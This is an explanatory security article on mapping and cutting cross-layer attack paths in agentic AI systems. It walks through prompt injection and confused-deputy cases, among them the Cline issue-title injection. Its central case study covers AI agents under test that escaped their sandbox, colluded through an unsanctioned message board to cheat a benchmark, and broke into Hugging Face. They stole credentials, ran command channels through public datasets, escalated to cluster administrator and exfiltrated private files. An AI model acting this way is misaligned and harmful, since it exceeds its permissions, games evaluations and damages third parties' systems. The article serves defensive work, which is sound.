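# Cross-layer attack paths in agentic AI systems: how to find them, rank them and cut them

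## The layers of an agentic AI system and what an attack path is

An agentic AI system is a language model that acts through tools, together with the servers, credentials, data stores and other software that let it act. An agent can look up an order, edit a file or send a payment without waiting for anyone, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. Developers use the word "agent" loosely, but a common short definition, which Willison (2025) heard from Anthropic's Hannah Moran, is "models using tools in a loop". In the loop, the model picks an action, software outside the model carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model picks again. Willison's longer version adds that the loop runs "to achieve a goal". The goal matters for security because an attacker who can change it often doesn't need to change anything else in the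 system.

The parts around the model all have weaknesses. Many look tolerable in isolation, such as a web page that strangers can edit or an account with slightly more rights than it needs, but they become dangerous when attackers combine them. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, reports that real incidents rarely depend on a single flaw. An attack path is an ordered chain of steps from something an attacker can already do to something the defender must protect. To follow one, a defender has to know the system's parts, and a single request passes through most of them.

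### One request, start to finish

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The software around the model puts this message in the model's input, below the retailer's standing instructions. It then searches the retailer's documents for passages about refunds and adds the closest matches. If the agent has memory, meaning notes it saved in earlier sessions, the software also adds any about this customer. The model receives all of this as one long text.

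Before it answers, the model usually produces a tool call, a structured request to look up the order, and a separate program carries it out. The order database restricts access, so the program presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a service. Here the identity is a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. The retailer's administrators decided what that account may read and change when they set up the agent. In a simple setup like this one, the database checks the account but does not receive the customer's identity. The order details are then added to the model's input, and the model makes another tool call to issue the refund before it writes a reply.

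In many companies, the program that carries out tool calls runs in a container, a packaged program that the server keeps partly separate from others. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running containers, and its documentation page *Containers* describes the package as holding the code, the libraries it depends on and default settings. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a set of worker machines that run containers and a control plane that manages those machines. An attacker who takes over one container initially controls only that container, but one who takes over the control plane can decide what runs on every machine in the cluster.

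But the container usually holds a credential. As Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains, Kubernetes by default gives the running software its service account's credentials, in current versions as a short-lived token that is renewed automatically. An intruder inside the container can generally read the token too. A copy used elsewhere works only until it expires, but an intruder who stays in the container can read each replacement. What the intruder can do with the token depends on the permissions administrators have granted the account. The default account has almost no permissions, and administrators can stop Kubernetes from supplying the token automatically.

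### The four layers

The components in this story fall into four layers.

| Layer | Components in the support agent | What control of them gives an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Servers, containers and the cluster; the programs behind the tools; service accounts and their credentials | The ability to run programs and to use the identities found there |
| Data | Refund documents, order records, the agent's memory, the model's training examples | Private records, or a say in what the model later reads or learns |
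| Model | The weights (the numbers that training produced) and any fine-tuned version of them | Influence over the response to every request the model serves |
| Agent goal | The task in hand, the plan for it and the next tool call | Direction of the agent's tools while the task lasts |

The model and the goal are separate layers, although both depend on the same weights. To change the model, an attacker needs write access to the weights or to the material it learns from, and the change then affects every user. To change the goal, an attacker only needs to get text into the model's input. The effect ends when that text leaves the input, unless the agent has copied it into memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) separates the two on similar grounds, since training a model to resist adversarial inputs does not catch a false premise that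 enters its reasoning while it works.

Published models divide the system into more layers. Chu's LASM has seven, and MAESTRO is another example, which *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes as also covering governance. Four layers are enough to show where control passes from one kind of component to another, though some components fit more than one layer. For example, the retailer's standing instructions are data while they sit in a file, but they start to shape the goal once the software loads them. Either label works as long as the defender's map shows the step from file to goal.

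### Edges, footholds and lateral movement

Security teams were mapping attack paths through office networks well before AI agents arrived. SpecterOps, the company behind the widely used mapping tool BloodHound, defines an attack path as a "chain of abusable privileges and user behaviors" that connects principals, which are objects that can log in and hold permissions. In its glossary's example, one user account has permission to reset the password of a second account, which has full control over one of the network's most critical objects. Neither step needs a software bug, because both use rights that somebody granted, quite possibly for good reasons.

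Each step in the chain is a directed edge, meaning that an attacker who holds one thing gains control of another. It helps to state exactly what each edge gives the attacker. With a credential that can only read the refund documents, the attacker can steal them, but the path stops there unless they contain something useful. If the credential can also write to the documents, the path continues to the agent, which may retrieve an altered passage the next time a customer asks for a refund.

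The SpecterOps definition is too narrow for agents in one respect. A refund document can carry an attacker's influence from one component to another, even though it cannot log in and so is not a principal. BloodHound can store other kinds of object, and a map of an agentic system must include documents, memory entries and tasks alongside accounts and machines.

A foothold is the first component an attacker controls inside the system, and it is often not the attacker's target. Lateral movement is the use of one controlled component to gain control of others. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes it in terms of remote systems on a network, which attackers often reach through several machines and accounts. Suppose the support agent accepts photos of damaged goods, and a flaw in the program that resizes them lets an intruder take over its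 container, which becomes the foothold. If the container's service account can open the order records, the intruder moves on to them and copies customers' addresses. This is a cross-layer attack path because its steps are in both the infrastructure and data layers. An attack graph combines all known steps of this kind in one diagram that a program can search.

Layers matter because many defences work inside only one of them. Chu offers a proof that a control that inspects only one layer's material is no help against an attack whose harmful content lies entirely in another. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions. A path that crosses layers does leave traces in each, but each control has only the traces from its own layer. A scan of the container may find the flawed photo program, and the database log will record a valid account reading orders, but neither shows that the two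 are connected.

### Authority and content

Control passes between components in two ways. The first is through authority, when an attacker uses an identity that the next component accepts. For example, an attacker copies the support agent's token and presents it to the order database, which returns the orders because the token is valid.

An attacker can control a later component through content if that component trusts data the attacker can write. For example, a supplier who can edit product pages adds a line to one of them saying that every order should be refunded in full. The agent retrieves the page, treats the line as company policy and issues the refunds.

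Stolen application tokens and tainted shared content are both older than AI agents, and MITRE's catalogue lists both. In the second, an attacker adds malicious code to a file on a shared drive and waits for somebody to open it. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew 284 distinct attacks from 98 sources, places a trust boundary wherever content, authority or state moves between parties with different levels of trust or privilege. State such as a memory entry can count as content that the agent reads in a later session.

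Content edges are harder to map than authority edges because content can wait before it takes effect. An attacker can insert something in one component that takes effect in another, perhaps much later, which Truong-Le and colleagues describe as a recurring feature of attacks on agents. Permission records show most authority edges, since they list who may use which account. To find a content edge, a defender has to work out what each component reads and who could have written it.

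An attacker can also use an agent's authority without stealing anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies give a hypothetical case in their 2026 guidance on agentic AI. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent did everything through its own account. Security specialists call an agent a confused deputy when an attacker induces it to use rights that the attacker lacks. Attack paths through agents often work this way, with the attacker supplying content and gaining the use of the agent's authority.

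### What an agent adds to ordinary software

Programmers know how to fix many confused deputies in conventional software. For example, a website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command risks having the database run that text as part of the command, an attack known as SQL injection. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as an instruction. David C (2025) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models allow no such separation, because instructions and data arrive in the same channel and the model predicts the next piece of text from all of it. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. This is called indirect prompt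 injection. Developers can make such attacks harder by marking off outside text and training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

Tool results enter by the same channel. Chu ranks the sources an agent should obey, from highest to lowest, as the developer, the operator, the user and the environment, which includes web pages and tool results. Chu says most agents implicitly treat material from the environment as highly trusted.

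An agent also chooses at run time which of its permissions to combine. A conventional refund program may have permission to read customers' emails and to issue refunds, but it connects the two only where a programmer wrote code to do so, and a reviewer can read that code. An agent with the same permissions may connect them whenever text in its input prompts it to. With ten tools, there are ninety ordered pairs in which one tool's output could feed a different tool, plus longer chains, and the designers are unlikely to have thought through all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about agents that chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. David C suggests that designers assume an injected instruction can make the agent do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

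Schneider (2026) argues in *AI agents as attack pivots* that using an agent as a pivot differs from ordinary credential abuse because the attacker never touches a credential, and only manipulates software that already holds one. Much of the defender's work is the same in both cases, since the service account's permissions still limit the damage. Replacing a stolen token locks out the thief, but replacing an agent's token doesn't stop the attack if the agent keeps reading hostile text, because the agent receives the new token and continues as before.

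### Paths run in several directions

An attack can cross the layers in several orders. One order is infrastructure, data, model, goal. An intruder takes over a server, uses its credentials to reach the training data and alters some examples, and the next version of the model then steers agents towards the intruder's goals. MITRE's tainted file example runs from data into infrastructure, since the attacker writes to a shared drive and ends up running code on somebody else's machine. One of Chu's example chains starts with a tool result and passes into the agent's memory. Another starts in a component from an outside supplier and goes through the model's weights into the agent's reasoning.

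In a case from February 2026, the attack path runs from the goal back to infrastructure. The developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort problem reports that the public filed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Schneider recounts how the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report's title could redirect this agent. The agent could run commands in the system that builds Cline's releases, so an attacker could use it to alter stored files that the next release would reuse. Those files could then capture the token Cline uses to publish to npm, a public registry of software packages. Control passes through content twice, in the title and in the stored files, and then through authority, in the token. A defender who drew edges only upwards, from servers towards agents, would have missed this path.

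Eight days after Khan's disclosure, somebody used a compromised token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed an extra package on the machines of developers who downloaded it. Cline's developers released a corrected version about eight hours later. Public information confirms the compromised token and the unauthorised release, but not that the intruder followed every step of Khan's route, though Schneider thinks this very likely.

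## A complete attack path: the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026

We can only infer part of the attacker's route in the Cline case. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face followed a longer path and is much better documented, because both Hugging Face and the company whose models carried out the attack have published detailed accounts.

The victim was Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied their software packages. Agents in several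 test runs then inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions, and went looking for them.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. It published a full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

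### From a public dataset to a foothold

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials on an improvised message board where agents in other test runs could collect them. This was a small step from the data layer to infrastructure. The accounts belonged to users of the site, so they gave no access to the company's internal systems, but they let the agents publish datasets. The agents might have managed without these accounts, since the site lets people sign up. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation from September 2026, describes agents trying to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups.

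Publishing mattered because Hugging Face's servers open datasets that strangers upload, for instance to show visitors the first rows. A worker does this. Each worker is one running copy of the processing program, and a machine can hold several. On 11 July an agent published a dataset in a file format that lets one file refer to data stored in another, and pointed the references at files on the worker itself. The worker opened them and returned their contents, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, through the public preview. The company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists the worker's source code among the files the agents obtained.

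By this point, a file in the data layer had yielded credentials in the infrastructure layer, though no agent had run a command at Hugging Face. Agents in separate test runs soon repeated the technique and shared a credential they had recovered. One of them used it to obtain another pair of credentials, for cloud storage.

The agents gained their foothold through a second flaw in the same loading program. The program treated part of a dataset's configuration as a template and evaluated the expressions in it, so a stranger's text could run as commands, much as in SQL injection. One agent confirmed, without running a command, that the flaw was usable. Soon afterwards an agent ran one, the first known case of an OpenAI agent executing its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

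Later that day an agent wrote a small control program and used the flaw to install it on workers. Every five seconds the program fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The agents were now using the data layer to direct machines in the infrastructure layer. Because the traffic went to Hugging Face's own site, a filter on suspicious destinations would probably have let it through. OpenAI counts 41 workers that ran the agents' code.

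### From one worker to several clusters

A worker runs in a container, which should keep an intruder away from the underlying machine. But cloud providers give each machine temporary credentials through an internal metadata service, and Hugging Face's containers could reach that service. An intruder with those credentials can pose as the machine.

What an agent gains by posing as the machine depends on what Kubernetes lets the machine do. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, could read details of its machine and container, but Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another, running on an unreleased research model, used Kubernetes' token-issuing function to get into a container that already had broad rights over its machine. That gave the agent root access, meaning full control of the machine.

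The IT firm noze adds clock times in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a close summary of Hugging Face's own report. According to noze, the agent had created a container with those broad rights by 19:53 UTC on 11 July, and it later ran copies of its program on eleven machines.

The biggest gain came later that evening, from a worker's service account token that could read the stored credential of a connector, part of the tool through which Hugging Face manages access to its clusters. Around midnight, an agent used this credential to list about 54 cluster destinations. Early on 12 July, agents showed that they could also make changes by creating containers in other connected clusters. At least one container had access to its host machine's files and processes. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrative and host-level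 access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Every step in that escalation was in the infrastructure layer.

### Into the private network and back to data

The agents had meanwhile found a key to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which admits approved machines to internal services. According to noze, an agent first used the key at 21:23 UTC on 11 July to enroll one of the compromised machines, more than an hour before the connector credential was used. According to OpenAI, agents also enrolled an outside application that they had taken over earlier and were using as a base. From there they could bypass the network restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories, and they downloaded four private ones.

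Source code is partly in the infrastructure layer because changing it can change the programs that servers run. On 13 July, agents used a recovered key to modify a private repository and open a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code. Opening it triggered the repository's automated checks, which ran a small program that sent a signal out over the network. The change never reached the main code or a release.

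The agents got back to data by using a signing key, which Hugging Face uses to issue identity tokens. noze reports that they found the key among the secrets stored in a cluster. Anyone who holds such a key can make valid tokens without stealing any more. On 12 July an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, and was the kind of material the agents had been looking for. In a separate test run, the agents copied a 16 MB private CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset.

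### The settings that joined the steps

OpenAI and noze between them describe a fairly ordinary weakness behind each of the main steps.

| From what to what | Layers | Weakness that joined them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public dataset to user accounts | Data to infrastructure | Somebody had published 14 working credentials |
| Uploaded dataset to a worker's secrets | Data to infrastructure | The loader checked remote addresses but not local file paths |
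| Uploaded dataset to commands on a worker | Data to infrastructure | The loader evaluated a stranger's text as code |
| Worker to root on its machine | Infrastructure | Containers could reach the machine's cloud credentials |
| Worker's token to several clusters | Infrastructure | The connector's account had full administrator rights by mistake |
| VPN key to private source code | Infrastructure | A valid key lay where running programs could read it |
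| Cluster secrets to a private benchmark file | Infrastructure to data | The token-signing key lay among those secrets |

The connector deserves the most attention. Its account belonged to a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights, because of an error that noze says dated from years before. The extra rights did no visible harm as long as only the access tool used the account. Once a worker's token could read the connector's credential, those rights let the attacker go from one compromised program to control of clusters unrelated to dataset processing. A reviewer who looked at only the account's rights or only the token's access could not have judged how serious either flaw was.

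noze argues that the chain depended more on identities than on flawed code, and for the second half of the path that is right. A scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities would not report the connector's group, the VPN key or the place where the signing key was kept, because in each case the software was working as designed. The first half is different. Without some flaw in the dataset loader, the agents would have had to find another way in. The loader had more than one, though. Besides the file-reading flaw and the template flaw, OpenAI describes a third, through which an agent made a worker return a small piece of its memory.

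### Where the two accounts differ

The figures of 41 workers, about 54 destinations and 13 hours come from OpenAI. Hugging Face counted the actions, and an interactive replay published with its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* puts the exact total at 17,613 between 9 and 13 July. noze's daily breakdown has 7,677 of them (44%) on 11 July.

That total counts actions from 9 July, when the agents were still setting up on the outside application, so it covers more than the roughly two and a half days that Hugging Face says they spent inside its own systems. It also includes only the actions the company could recover, mostly from logs that the agents left on that application. Swarm traces later decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from chains of public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched what it had found, and said they were duplicates of code it already knew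 about. The larger number doesn't show that the total is wrong, because it counts pieces of code rather than actions.

OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on the main sequence of events but describe the attacker differently. Hugging Face describes a single autonomous agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models. OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs, with one instance of the research model responsible for the principal chain and others repeating or extending parts of it. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, support OpenAI's description. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the benchmark, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. From inside Hugging Face's network, commands arriving through shared channels may well have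 looked like the work of one agent.

The accounts also differ on how much control the agents had. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's report, the connector credential gave administrator access to several internal clusters from 22:43 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI says an agent read the credential shortly before midnight and gained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI describes administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. Hugging Face may be describing what the credential permitted, while OpenAI's narrower wording may cover what it could confirm an agent had done with it. Defenders should plan for everything the credential permitted, since a later intruder with the same credential would have all of its rights.

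The accounts also differ on a smaller point, whether agents changed source code. noze reports that Hugging Face confirmed the agents had write access but found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes in its review. OpenAI says agents modified a private repository and opened a pull request from a branch. It adds that the branch no longer exists, so both accounts could be true if the review describes only what remained afterwards. In that case, anyone who checked only the state of the repository would have missed the attempt.

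There is less outside evidence for the events at Hugging Face than the volume of writing suggests. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They studied how the agents behaved, so their work is a better check on the number and purpose of the agents than on the state of Hugging Face's clusters.

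The best independent traces are files that the agents left in public. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, catalogues 547 objects in two public repositories that the agents had used to pass material. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them. The objects include the agents' tools, the output of their commands and copied files with their contents largely intact.

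### Where the path stopped

Hugging Face says the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets. In the version of its summary that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes the contents as challenge solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym. Schneier quotes a more cautious version, in which the names and files only "suggest a connection" to those benchmarks. The agents also read one kind of customer record, operational data about search queries to the dataset server. According to noze, they read the internal database behind that server but never wrote to it, and network records rule out a bulk copy.

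OpenAI's list of private data is harder to match to the five datasets. It includes ten protected rows from what OpenAI calls a model evaluation dataset, and a small number of rows that an agent copied from a private dataset into a public one. These rows may come from the same five datasets, but OpenAI does not say so. The private material involved also went beyond customer content. Swarm traces found that agents searched Slack, Hugging Face's staff messaging system, for information about the evaluation.

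Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published software packages and container images, and noze reports that they matched their expected digital fingerprints. The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

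So the documented path runs from data to infrastructure and back to data. It never passes through the model layer or the goal of any agent that Hugging Face runs. The agents were apparently trying to get benchmark solutions, and altering a model would not have helped them. The models may still have been within reach, because the agents had administrator rights over infrastructure and write access to source code, and an intruder trying to change a model could plausibly start from either. The published evidence doesn't establish whether either led to stored weights at Hugging Face.

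### Was it an AI incident at all?

Several security writers say the excitement about AI hides a conventional break-in. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* makes the point in its title (RCE, or remote code execution, means running one's own commands on someone else's machine). SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the novelty was the operator's speed and autonomy, and recommends familiar remedies such as narrow permissions and short-lived credentials.

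Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, gives the fullest version of the argument, mostly about OpenAI's side of the incident. The test environment isolated the agents from one another but gave them all access to one shared service, which was also connected to the internet. Horatau concludes that almost everything OpenAI presents as a result about the models' capability depended on both the models and a badly designed environment. Much the same could be said of Hugging Face, because an agent can't turn a worker's token into control of several clusters unless somebody has given a connector too many rights.

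Hugging Face concedes much of this. In the passages that skybrian quotes, the company calls the individual weaknesses familiar and says a capable human attacker could have found and exploited them. That leaves little dispute about the techniques. Every step inside Hugging Face used a known technique that has a standard fix.

The entry point is less clearly specific to AI. Hugging Face's first disclosure calls the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". A platform like Hugging Face has to open complicated files from strangers because sharing those files is its business. But a retailer that accepts customers' photos also has to open files from strangers, and programs that resize images have had many serious flaws. AI companies differ in what they tend to keep near the pipeline, such as training data, evaluation sets and model weights.

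The intrusion's strongest claim to novelty is that AI agents carried it out. Hugging Face argues that the agents could test far more paths than a person could, replace failed ones faster and hide the successful one in noise. The number of actions is weak evidence for this. The 17,613 recovered actions averaged about one every 22 seconds from first to last, and ordinary scanning programs have long worked much faster. But a scanner repeats checks that somebody wrote in advance. By Hugging Face's account, the agents switched channels when blocked, returned to earlier leads and rebuilt their tools each time a short-lived environment disappeared. Attackers used to need skilled people for that kind of persistence. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes from the case that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find an exploit if one exists. A single intrusion,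 in which most attempts led nowhere, is too little evidence for that conclusion.

Some of the disagreement arises because people are addressing different questions. One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and is concerned with why hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for. That concern can be justified even if every flaw at Hugging Face was routine.

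The objection is mostly right about which edges to draw in an attack graph. Before July 2026, a competent reviewer of cloud permissions could have found the connector, the reachable metadata service and the badly placed signing key without knowing anything about language models. The operator matters more when the defender estimates how likely each edge is. Security teams often leave a weakness unfixed because an attacker would have to notice an obscure combination of settings and spend days on dead ends to exploit it, but at Hugging Face, agents got through that kind of work over a weekend.

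## Deciding what to map: targets, components and identities

A competent reviewer who examined the connector at Hugging Face could have found that it was misconfigured, but someone asked to secure dataset processing would have had little reason to look at the tool staff use to manage clusters. The first step in mapping is therefore to decide what to include.

### Targets and starting positions

A list of known flaws is a poor starting point for the map, even though scanners produce one automatically. It leaves out weaknesses in software that works as designed, like most of those in the second half of the Hugging Face path. The defender also has no clear point at which to stop, because a large system usually has more flaws than anyone can trace and most of them don't lead to anything important.

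Choosing targets limits the search. For most companies, targets include customer records, model weights, and the power to publish code or move money. The defender can work backwards from each target, asking what can read, change or use it. It also helps to write down what losing the target would mean. An attacker needs only read access to copy model weights but needs write access to alter them, and the two paths may share few steps.

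Starting from valuables is an old idea. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) notes that OCTAVE, a general method for managing security risk, builds its threat profiles around an organisation's assets. But defenders may list only what they value themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for benchmark solutions, which a company ranking its data by commercial importance could easily have left out. The list should therefore include things that outsiders might want, as well as things that give access to many targets at once, such as a key that signs identity tokens.

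The path starts with whatever an outsider can already do. Chu distinguishes three positions. An external attacker has no access to the system but can put content where an agent will find it. A semi-trusted attacker has legitimate but limited access, like a customer with an account. A supply-chain attacker can alter a model, tool or software library before it reaches the system. For the retailer's support agent, the first might send an email that the agent reads, the second might ask for a refund through the chat, and the third might publish a new version of the library that resizes photos. Leaked credentials are another starting point, as the Hugging Face case showed. Chu also counts other agents as possible attackers, which matters wherever one agent accepts messages from another.

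### The inventory

Between the starting positions and the targets are the components, and the defender needs slightly different facts about each kind.

| What to list | What to record about each item |
| --- | --- |
| Servers, containers and the programs behind tools | What they accept from outside; which credentials they can read |
| Data stores, including documents, agent memory and training data | Who can write to them; what reads them, and when |
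| Models | Where the files came from; who can replace or fine-tune them |
| Agents | Their standing instructions, tools and memory; whose text reaches their input |
| Identities | What each may do; where its credentials are; which components can use it; when access expires |

For an agent's data stores, who can write to them matters at least as much as who can read them, but reviewers who are used to privacy work tend to record only who can read them. A guide to the layers of MAESTRO, Huang's proposed framework, includes the question "Who can modify source documents?" and another about whether agents share memory.

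An agent chooses a tool by reading its description, which often comes from an outside supplier through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The most frequent combination that Truong-Le and colleagues report is an attack planted in a tool's description or input format that takes effect when the agent selects or uses a tool. They found 33 of these. The inventory should therefore list who can edit each description and whether a supplier can change it after the company has reviewed it.

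Identities need their own list, because several components may share one identity and one component may use several identities. The list should cover people as well as software. Since June, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has included the use of stolen browser cookies, which let an attacker continue a session that someone else has logged in to. With an administrator's cookie, the attacker may be able to reconfigure an agent without sending it a hostile instruction.

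A practical way to fill in the table is to follow one customer request, one software release and one model update from start to finish, listing everything they touch. For each item, the defender asks what can write to it and which identities it can use, adds anything new to the list, and repeats until nothing new turns up. The defender usually can't get these answers for an outside supplier, so the supplier becomes a starting position. Comparing the finished list with the cloud provider's record of accounts can reveal omissions, because an account nobody can explain probably belongs to an unlisted component.

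### What inventories tend to leave out

A defender who traces only customer requests will miss the systems that build, test and monitor the agent. In the Cline case, a stranger could use text to gain the ability to publish software through one of these systems, the build pipeline. Package mirrors, which are internal copies of public software packages, are also easy to overlook, but OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through the service that provided theirs.

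Evaluation environments can deserve more attention than production, because testers may switch off safeguards there on purpose, as OpenAI had done. Huang's framework gives evaluation and monitoring their own layer, and Huang warns that logs and dashboards can leak sensitive information. Logs can also influence agents. If a company has an agent read its logs to diagnose faults, anyone who can cause a line to appear in a log can put text in that agent's input.

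MITRE names several more places an attacker may move to: model registries (which store versions of a model), experiment trackers (which record training runs), vector databases (which let software search text by meaning), notebooks where researchers run code, and training pipelines. Huang adds container images and the scripts that create cloud resources. A change to one of those scripts can affect every machine created from it.

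### What each published checklist helps find

No published checklist replaces the inventory, but each is good at catching particular omissions.

| Checklist | Most useful for finding | What it leaves to the defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAESTRO | Forgotten components, especially in deployment, testing and monitoring | Joining threats into chains |
| LASM | Content that waits in memory or a model before it takes effect | Servers, containers and cloud accounts |
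| OWASP's agent threats | Kinds of failure that nobody on the team has considered | Where in the system each could happen |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques against AI components | Which technique makes which other one possible |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Techniques against ordinary networks and cloud services | Much of what happens inside an agent |

MAESTRO's seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Huang lists threats for each layer, 50 in all, and adds five that cross layers: supply chain attacks, lateral movement, privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread from agent to agent. Huang's example of a cross-layer path runs from a container through an agent's data store to the next update of the model. The MAESTRO guide says that cross-layer analysis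 typically produces the most valuable findings, which is plausible, but a team that works through the layers in order will spend most of its time on threats within single layers.

Chu's LASM divides the agent itself more finely, into the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tool use, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of suppliers, and governance. It has no separate layer for servers and cloud accounts, so much of the Hugging Face path would fit it badly. Its strength is that it also sorts attacks by the delay between planting and harm. The harm can come within a single call to the model, later in the same session, or in a different session. In the slowest class, the delay isn't tied to sessions, because the attacker altered the model's weights or the agent's behaviour drifts gradually. Chu points out that an attack through memory looks like a normal write in one session and a normal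 read in another, so neither session holds evidence of both. The inventory should therefore record, for every data store, how long content stays and what would bring it back into an agent's input.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists 15 threats to AI agents, numbered T1 to T15. They include memory poisoning (planting entries that later mislead the agent), tool misuse and identity spoofing. The MAESTRO guide assigns the threats to layers, but its tables omit T11, unexpected code execution. That kind of step gave the agents their foothold at Hugging Face, so it's safer to start from OWASP's full list.

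An OWASP label identifies the type of failure but not where it happened. Chu describes two incidents that OWASP's label for insecure plugins covers. In one, an MCP server for sending email leaked messages through blind copies. In the other, a file in a software project led the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. A company would prevent the first by checking what its suppliers deliver, and the second by isolating what the agent's tools return.

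### ATLAS and lateral movement

ATLAS groups its techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve. Its tactics include lateral movement, which MITRE dates to 27 October 2025. A March 2026 note that said ATLAS left out lateral movement, which would be a serious gap for anyone mapping paths, was out of date. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counts 15 tactics in the September 2025 version, and the July 2026 version has 16.

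MITRE's coverage of lateral movement is still thin. It links only three techniques to that tactic, not counting their variants: phishing, invoking an agent's tools, and using stolen tokens or cookies in place of a password. It lists other steps that take an attacker from one component to the next under different tactics, so a defender looking for edges has to read the whole catalogue. For example, poisoning data that an agent's tool retrieves is listed under persistence, and collecting passwords through an agent's tools is listed under credential access.

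The catalogue also changes quickly, so any claim about what ATLAS lacks needs to give the version number. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that one project with industry helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and variants.

ATT&CK is MITRE's older and much larger catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques for company networks in the October version, with 479 variants. That version also added techniques aimed at AI, and Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* includes prompt injection among them. Most of the steps inside Hugging Face were ordinary cloud and cluster intrusions, so a team using only ATLAS would map the longest part of that path with the smaller catalogue. Many ATLAS entries list their ATT&CK counterpart, so a team can easily use both without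 counting a technique twice.

### How well research covers these attacks

Checklists reflect what researchers have chosen to study. Chu sorted 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 into a grid of seven layers and four time classes, which produced 144 entries because some papers fit more than one cell. Only nine entries (6.3%) concern the two slowest classes of attack on coordination, suppliers or governance, although those cells make up 21% of the grid. Chu says the most severe threats fall in those cells, but the counts can't establish that. One person did all the sorting, and the search excluded most vendor advisories and hacker-conference talks, where evidence of real attacks often appears first. It is safer to assume that a defender can learn very little about the risk of, say, a tool supplier slowly corrupting an agent from the lack of published examples.

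Truong-Le and colleagues searched more widely for their November 2026 review. They looked for academic papers, followed citations, and added advisories and incident reports up to July 2026. They screened 186 sources and kept those that described a concrete attack, safeguard or effect on an agent's actions. They counted attacks separately only if the mechanism or the conditions for carrying them out differed, so the same trick delivered by email and by web page could count once.

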